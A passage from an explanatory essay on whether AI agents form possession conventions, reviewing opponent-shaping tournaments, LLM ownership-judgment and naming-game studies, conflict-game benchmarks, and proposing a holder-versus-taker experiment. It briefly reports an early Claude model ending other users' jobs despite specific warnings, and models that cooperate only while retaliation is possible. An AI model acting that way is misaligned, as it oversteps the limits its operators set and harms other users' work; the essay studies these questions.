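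The shaper won by swerving much less early in training, until the opponent gave way. A program that always went straight might have done as well, so the Chicken result shows the power of commitment more than subtle steering of the opponent. The shaper also didn't face a settled convention, since its opponent was still learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one small model that could only choose between two actions, and they note that agents able to talk might behave differently.

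### When both sides try to teach

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, ran a tournament that included Chicken. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds. If one player went straight and the other swerved, the first got 4 and the second got 1. If both swerved, each got 3, and if both went straight, they crashed and got 0. Their own method, DUOS, learns a rule for updating its behaviour from its own experience. In this tournament it used a rule trained only on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows the average payoff per round for the method named on the left, and the last column is that method's average against all six other entrants.

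| | Against M-FOS | Against SHAPER | Against a naive learner | Against DUOS | Tournament average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | – | 0.06 | 3.91 | 0.30 | 1.34 |
| SHAPER | 0.26 | – | 3.92 | 0.27 | 1.35 |
| Naive learner | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| DUOS | 0.11 | 0.07 | 3.51 | 2.92 | 1.52 |

M-FOS and SHAPER took almost everything from the naive learner, which treats its opponent as fixed. But they crashed in nearly every round against each other, and the naive learner outscored both over the whole tournament. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two methods learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners. DUOS spent 40% of its original training with copies of itself, and when two copies played each other, they mostly swerved.

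The choice between shaping and learning naively is like the Hawk-Dove game. A shaper does best among naive learners, but a naive learner does better against a shaper than another shaper does. If successful methods spread, the population should therefore contain both. Suppose two naive learners average 3, the most they can in this game, and two shapers average 0.16. Both types then do equally well when about 53% of the population are shapers. At that point everyone averages 1.9, compared with 3 if all were naive learners.

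LOLA can produce the same deadlock. *COLA* (2022) calls its behaviour "arrogant" because each learner assumes that it can shape a naive opponent and need not adapt to being shaped. In the Hawk-Dove example, when both learners always fight, each one's slope is −2 + 12η. If η is above 1/6, the slope is positive and both keep fighting, each expecting the other to back down. At η = 0.2, two LOLA learners that start equally aggressive always end in this deadlock.

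Agents that understand each other's aims can still fight for a long time. Suppose an owner and an intruder each know that the other is waiting for it to give in. The first to give in yields forever, getting 0 in every contest from then on while the other gets 2. Ignoring the rare contests in which both give in at once, each is indifferent between giving in and fighting on if the other gives in with probability (1 − d)/(2 − d) per contest. They fight about ten times on average before one gives in at d = 0.95, and about 50 times at d = 0.99. More patient agents fight for longer because there is more to win. The fighting uses up the whole expected gain, as in the war of attrition described earlier.

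### Retaliation

The incentives that tempt an intruder to teach can also protect an owner. Under Levine and Fudenberg's argument, the advantage goes to whichever side is patient and has a visible record, and in many settings this will be the owner. An agent that runs a service on one server for a year may meet thousands of passing programs, most of them only once. If they can see its record, it needs to fight only a few before the rest stop trying to displace it. They would respect this owner because of its reputation, and a new owner would have to earn its own.

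A method called Advantage Alignment builds a form of retaliation into learning. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two agents comes to

own advantage + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × other's advantage

An action's advantage is how much better its result is than the agent's usual result in that situation, β sets the strength of the shaping, and γ is the discount factor. The added term favours actions that help the other side if the agent has recently done well, and actions that harm the other side if it has done badly. So an owner that has just lost a resource would have more reason to fight the agent that took it, and less reason to fight one that had left it alone.

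The method works with standard policy-gradient training and with more than two agents, but its results may be hard to repeat. Lee and colleagues left it out of their tournament after six attempts to reproduce its published result in the Prisoner's Dilemma all failed. A better-established result of this kind is that two LOLA learners learn to play tit for tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports.

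### Taking turns

Two agents that remember their last contest can also take turns getting the resource, regardless of who holds it. With V = 2, each then averages 1, the same as under a possession convention if each is the owner equally often. If one agent is nearly always the owner, a possession convention would give that agent almost everything. The other would then have a reason to fight for a better arrangement, whereas under turn-taking it already gets half.

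Agents can settle a contest by whose turn it is, just as they can by who holds the resource. Under either convention, an agent that breaks the pattern does worse immediately, so turn-taking needs no threat to sustain it. But agents must remember the last contest to know whose turn it is. Turn-taking also requires handing over the resource, which could be wasteful if the holder has to stop halfway through a job.

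Forward-looking agents have more reason to agree to take turns than myopic ones. An owner that foresees a long struggle over who yields may prefer to give up every second contest, because taking turns gives each side an average payoff of 1, while the struggle has an expected payoff of 0.

Ordinary learners do not reliably find this solution. In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained groups of two to ten Q-learners to compete for a resource worth 100. An agent that reached it alone got the full amount. If several arrived together, each got a fraction, but if the whole group arrived at once, nobody got anything. Under perfect alternation, each of n agents would win exactly once in every n consecutive episodes.

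With two agents, one ended up with a monopoly. With three or more, total rewards were nearly equal, but the agents alternated less well than agents that moved at random, scoring 7% to 35% lower on one measure of alternation. The gap was widest with three agents. The agents did worse than random even in versions of the game where they could see who had won the previous episode. An operator who checked only the totals would have thought the arrangement fair, although some agents faced long and unpredictable waits.

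The learners gave future rewards a weight of 0.999 per step, so they were not short-sighted in the usual sense. But they treated one another as part of the environment and did not consider what their actions would teach the others. Their learning rate was also high, at 0.3, and the earlier calculations show that a single bad result can then reverse a habit. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that their finding concerns how to measure coordination, and that a stronger algorithm might do better. They also cite experiments in which turn-taking did emerge in two-player versions of the game. In one of these, it was more common among learners that gave extra weight to losses.

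## Do language-model agents inherit human possession norms?

A language model may already have a rule about possession before its first contest, because it learned from human writing, which is full of owners, thieves, borrowed tools and queues. Simpler learners, such as Q-learners, start with no habits and have to discover such a rule through fights.

Even a slight inherited preference for owners could decide which convention forms. In the learning equations for separate roles, when C is greater than V, every mixed population in which owners start out more aggressive than intruders ends at owner-respect. If a large population of language-model agents began by fighting 34% of the time as owners and 33% as intruders, and then learned from payoffs as those equations describe, it would therefore come to respect ownership. If V exceeds C, both sides learn to fight and the preference disappears.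 An agent that has stopped learning could keep the habit even where it no longer improves its payoff.

Human text contains different rules about possession, though. People in a queue are served in order of arrival, stolen goods legally belong to the owner even while the thief has them, and parents tell children to take turns. Advice on running computers often recommends deleting a stale lock or ending a stuck process. A model could learn to respect possession in one setting and disregard it in another.

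To say that models have inherited human possession norms could mean three different things:

- Models judge who owns a thing much as people do.
- They act on these judgments when they control tools or play a game.
- They still do so when they would gain by acting otherwise.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. For example, an agent can know who owns something without respecting their possession of it. A pickpocket usually knows whose wallet it is, and the early Claude model that ended other users' jobs despite specific warnings could presumably have identified whose jobs they were.

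### How models judge ownership

*Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of 108 people in China with those of 24 model configurations. In each of its 42 short scenarios, two to four parties had some claim to the same thing. For example, one person supplied the gold and another made the necklace, or one person found an object on another's land. Each respondent divided 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the thing belonged to each. The models answered every scenario five times, each time in a fresh context.

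The researchers measured the similarity of two answers as the share of points that both allocate the same way. If one person splits 100 points 80–20 and another splits them 50–50, 30 points would have to move to make the answers identical, so the similarity is 0.7.

| Pairs compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.700 |
| A person and a model | 0.698 |
| Two models | 0.829 |

A model's answers were thus about as close to a person's as another person's would be. This supports the first claim, but only on average. The models divided the points more evenly than people did. On a scale from 0 (one claimant gets everything) to 1 (equal shares), the models averaged 0.79 and people 0.51. With two claimants, those scores correspond to splits of roughly 76–24 and 89–11.

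A convention depends on agents agreeing with one another, not necessarily with people, so the high similarity between models is promising. Xiao and colleagues found that the models shared a single judgment in 28 scenarios, while people did so in only 18. In one scenario, a blacksmith forged a sword from someone else's iron. People split into two groups, one giving the smith about 14 points and the other about 70, while the models agreed on 70.

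The pattern was reversed in the amber scenario. One person uncovers a piece of amber on a beach, but a wave carries it off before she can pick it up. Someone else later finds and takes it. People typically gave all 100 points to the later finder, the only one who ever held the amber. The models split into two groups, one giving the later finder about 40 points and the other about 70, with the rest going to the first discoverer.

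Software agents could have the same dispute. Suppose agent A discovers a free processor but loses its connection, and agent B later finds the processor and starts a job. If A comes from the group that favours discoverers and B from the group that favours finders, each considers itself the main owner. If the groups are swapped, each considers the other the main owner. As with the late booking described earlier, agents that both respect ownership can still fight because they disagree about what creates it.

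Models also differed from people when a scenario said that others treated a later holder as the owner. Models gave that holder about 16 points more than in a comparable scenario without such recognition, while people gave about 4 points less. If models acted in line with these responses, a public register of holders might influence them more than it would influence people. The scenarios differed in other details too, so recognition may not be the whole cause.

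These results concern disputes between other parties, in which the model had nothing to gain. The scenarios involved mainly everyday objects, and people elsewhere may judge them differently from participants in China. A division of points also does not translate directly into Hawk or Dove, because an agent that gives itself 30 points might yield, ask for a share or fight for the whole. Xiao and colleagues say it remains untested whether the judgments guide behaviour in realistic settings.

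### Conventions among language models

Language models might also develop a convention among themselves. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a naming game. In each interaction, two agents chosen at random from a population of 24 picked one of ten letters each. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention a population.

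The naming game resembles the choice between the two possession conventions, and its payoffs are in the same ratio as those in the worked example (1 for a match and −0.5 for a mismatch). But it has no roles and no equivalent of an agent that always fights or always yields.

Populations of all four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, settled on a shared letter. Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference before their first interaction. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time at first, which is consistent with chance, but about 56% of the time by their third interaction.

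The bias came from how agents reacted to a failure. An agent that had matched once on M and then failed with it kept M 16% of the time. After the same experience with Q, an agent kept Q only 6% of the time. So when one agent of each kind failed to match, M gained a user about 15% of the time and Q about 5%. In most other cases the two agents swapped letters, which left the totals unchanged.

The earlier models gave neither possession convention an advantage when the roles differed only in name, because they assumed that swapping the labels would not change how agents learn. For Llama, swapping them did make a difference, even when the labels were just Q and M, and words such as "owner" and "newcomer" carry far more meaning. A population of language-model agents might therefore consistently favour one possession convention even if its members seemed neutral when tested alone. The naming game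 cannot show whether that convention would favour owners.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the losing letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn the established choice, depending on the model and the letter. One Llama 3.1 population abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. An inherited preference could thus make one possession convention very hard to displace and the other too fragile to last.

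When people and agents share a group, the people may pick up the agents' habits. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), mixed groups developed shared descriptions through repeated conversations in random pairs. A small proportion of agents helped the group settle on the people's expressions, while a moderate proportion disrupted agreement. With a high proportion, the group agreed again, but on the agents' expressions. People at first resisted wording from partners they believed were AI, then gradually adopted it.

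### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such experiments. A model that recognises the game could reproduce the known result without any convention having emerged. They gave 14 models the rules and asked what theory the setup resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer correctly predicted that everyone would settle on one option.

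The advice to repeat a successful choice cannot produce a shared convention by itself. Suppose agents remember only their last interaction, and each keeps its letter after a match and switches to its partner's after a mismatch. With two letters, mismatched agents simply swap, so a population that starts with 12 agents on each letter will always have 12 on each. Llama's agents followed this rule closely after their first interaction, repeating a successful letter 99% of the time and switching after a failure 97% of the time. Their agreement must have come from the way they used longer histories.

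In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. An agent that acted on that answer and stuck to its first successful letter would prevent wider agreement, because different pairs succeed with different letters at first.

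The paper's argument from committed minorities is weaker. The argument is that agents following a memorised script would keep the established letter instead of giving in to a minority. But a model could also have learned from text to adapt when a partner keeps choosing something else. The spontaneous change in populations of Llama agents is harder to explain as a known result, although the preference behind it may still come from training data.

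Barrie and Törnberg also point out that the simulation code cuts an agent's list of names to the last one that matched, which makes further matches more likely. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this is a standard part of the naming game. They describe a prompt that offers each agent the full list of names every time, so the agent could still choose a different one.

Bin Tareaf (2026) tested this more directly in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. He ran 12 small open models through five games, compared their behaviour with published results from people, and separately asked the models whether they recognised the experiments. Recognition did not predict behaviour in any of the games, which counts against the simplest version of the objection.

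Ten of the 12 models formed naming conventions, but their agents didn't always do so by adjusting to one another. With five of these models, agents matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in a list that every agent saw in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, these populations still agreed on a name, but needed between 75 and 129 interactions instead of 50, the earliest point at which his method could detect a convention. Of the eight models tested this way, seven still agreed in every run. In the classical naming game, where agents start with no knowledge, agreement took a median of 2,076 interactions.

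These models apparently shared a preference for certain names, and they also adjusted to one another once the common order was gone. Both could happen in contests over resources. If every model already tends to let the holder keep the resource, agents may avoid fights from the start without negotiating.

The data-leakage objection covers two cases when applied to possession. A model that leaves a resource alone because it learned from human text to respect holders has inherited the norm, which is what this section investigates. But a model may instead identify the prompt as a Hawk-Dove game with an owner and reproduce the textbook answer, in which case it may behave differently when the same conflict is between two jobs on a server. These cases are hard to distinguish in an experiment that presents a payoff table.

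### Chicken and Battle of the Sexes

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on conflict games. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, labeling the options with neutral letters and shuffling their order. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played both one another and fixed strategies. The other nine, all frontier models, played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

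In Chicken, which has the structure of Hawk-Dove, most models were cautious. Affonso's index of risk-taking was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25, so those models rarely drove straight on. Most models were also cautious in the similarity experiments described earlier.

A model this cautious would appear to respect possession as an intruder, but it would also give up what it holds as an owner. Suppose two agents each play Hawk 9% of the time, whether they are owner or intruder. They fight in fewer than 1% of contests, and both play Dove in 83%. With V = 2 and C = 6, each averages about 0.98 if two Doves can share the prize, but only about 0.15 if two Doves leave it unused. A newcomer that always played Hawk would average about 1.6 against them. Respect for possession requires agents that resist when they are owners, and the Chicken results don't show whether models would do so, because the game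 has no owner.

Models that yield in Chicken may still retaliate in other games. In Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. A model that retaliates like this might well defend a resource against someone who had taken it before. It might also retaliate when someone resisted its own attempt to take a resource.

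In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. In Affonso's version, the players get 10 and 7 if they match on one option, 7 and 10 if they match on the other, and nothing if they don't match. Two companies face a similar problem if one company's agents are usually owners and the other's are usually intruders. Each would prefer the convention that favours its own agents, but both lose if they follow different conventions.

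Affonso reports coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85, but these combine Battle of the Sexes with other games, including matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching. Some opponents in the coordination games were also programs that always chose the same option or alternated, so a model could match them just by noticing the pattern. The rates are therefore weak evidence about whether two models could settle a real disagreement over which convention to follow.

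### When breaking the norm pays

None of this evidence directly tests the third claim, that models respect possession even when doing so leaves them worse off. Other games suggest that models may differ widely on this. When the prize outweighs the harm of a fight, Hawk-Dove becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, and four of the ten games in Affonso's cooperation category are versions of it. Average cooperation across all ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

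Cooperation also changed greatly between versions from the same company. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% to 57%. The models were presumably trained on much the same kinds of human text, so the changes must have come from later training or other differences between them. An operator could not assume that a model that respected possession would still do so after an upgrade.

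The last round of a repeated game is especially informative because the opponent can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% and 57% of the time in the same rounds. If the same difference appeared in contests over resources, some models would respect a holder only while they expected to meet it again. The frontier models had so few trials that the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall from 54% to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

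Bin Tareaf's ultimatum-game experiment distinguishes more clearly between a human habit and a response to payoffs. One player offers a share of 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In an altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have refused any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models set its minimum at 40.

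Qwen3-32B behaved as though it had recalled the human limit. It had no clear limit in the ordinary game. In the altered game, where rejecting an offer earned 40 points, it rejected offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both games, even one of 10 points in the altered game. Its play in the ordinary game alone might have looked rational.

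A study of possession would face the same ambiguity. A model that never takes what another agent holds may be respecting the holder, avoiding a fight, or failing to notice that taking is profitable. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by changing what the model stands to gain.

Further training could also remove whatever a model has inherited. Training on the payoffs of Chicken changed how the two copies of Gemma described earlier played. One copy came to yield and the other didn't, and which one yielded varied between runs. The pretraining text therefore hadn't fixed who would yield, at least in a game without owners.

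### An experiment with a holder and a taker

None of these studies gave one model possession of a resource and rewarded another for taking it. The agents that shared a server in Anthropic's experiment fought over a program, but none began with an established claim. A suitable experiment could use one fast processor and two agents, each trying to maximise the score for its own task. One agent's job would already be running on the processor when the other arrived. The newcomer could stop that job or use a slower machine, and the holder could resist or move its job elsewhere.

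The researchers would then vary who holds the processor and what a fight does to the scores. An inherited norm, self-interest and general caution lead to different behaviour:

| Situation | Inherited respect for possession | Concern only for own score | General caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival holds the processor and will fight; V = 2, C = 6 | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Rival holds it and will fight; V = 6, C = 2 | Leaves it | Fights | Leaves it |
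| Rival holds it but cannot resist | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |
| Both arrive together at a free processor; V = 2, C = 6 | Gives no answer | Fights about a third of the time | Yields |
| The agent itself holds it and a newcomer may fight; V = 2, C = 6 | Defends it | Defends it if the newcomer will probably yield | Yields |

The first row cannot distinguish between the explanations, although the Hawk-Dove model describes that case. The third row is the hardest test of the norm, because a newcomer that leaves the processor alone gives up a guaranteed gain. The last row tests whether the model also follows the convention when it is the owner.

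The researchers should control for wording. Some agents would read that the processor "belongs to" the rival, others that the rival's job "is running on" it, and others only that the rival is in "state 1" and they are in "state 2". If newcomers hold back only in the first version, they are responding to the vocabulary of ownership, and may ignore a running process that nobody has described in those terms. The researchers should also shuffle the order in which the actions are listed. In Bin Tareaf's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, listing the two actions in reverse order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

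Role labels meant to be neutral may still influence the model, as the letters Q and M did. Each agent should therefore play both roles, and each label should mark the holder in half of the trials. To separate the effect of holding from that of discovery, some trials could copy the amber scenario, with one agent finding the processor first and the other starting the first job.

The task should look like ordinary computing work, without a payoff table, so that models are less likely to recognise a famous game. The researchers could ask separate copies of the models whether they recognise the experiment and check whether recognition predicts behaviour. They should also tell some agents that this is their last contest and that no other agent will see the result, so that neither retaliation nor reputation gives them a reason to hold back.

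If newcomers respect holders, they may have learned to do so from human text or from later training. Developers train models to avoid damaging other people's work, which is closer to an imposed rule than to a norm absorbed from text. It would help to compare a finished model with its earlier version, trained only to predict text, although the earlier version may be too poor at using tools for anything but a simple choice. The original text is the likelier source if both versions leave the processor alone, and later training is likelier if only the finished model does.

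Another test would place a model among programs that follow the reverse convention, in which owners yield and newcomers take. With V = 2 and C = 6, a model that kept respecting owners would average −0.5 per contest, while one that switched to the reverse convention would average 1. A model that switches after a few losses has inherited only a starting point that experience can override. If it keeps losing for a hundred contests, it has either a very strong norm or no ability to learn from the record of past contests. Researchers could tell which by giving it the same record with meaningless labels in place of possession and seeing whether it adapts.

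The test also needs enough trials. Suppose newcomers leave a held processor alone 90% of the time, and an unheld one that a rival also wants 70% of the time. About 62 independent contests of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each model would need its own set of contests, since Affonso's results give little reason to expect one company's model to behave like another's.
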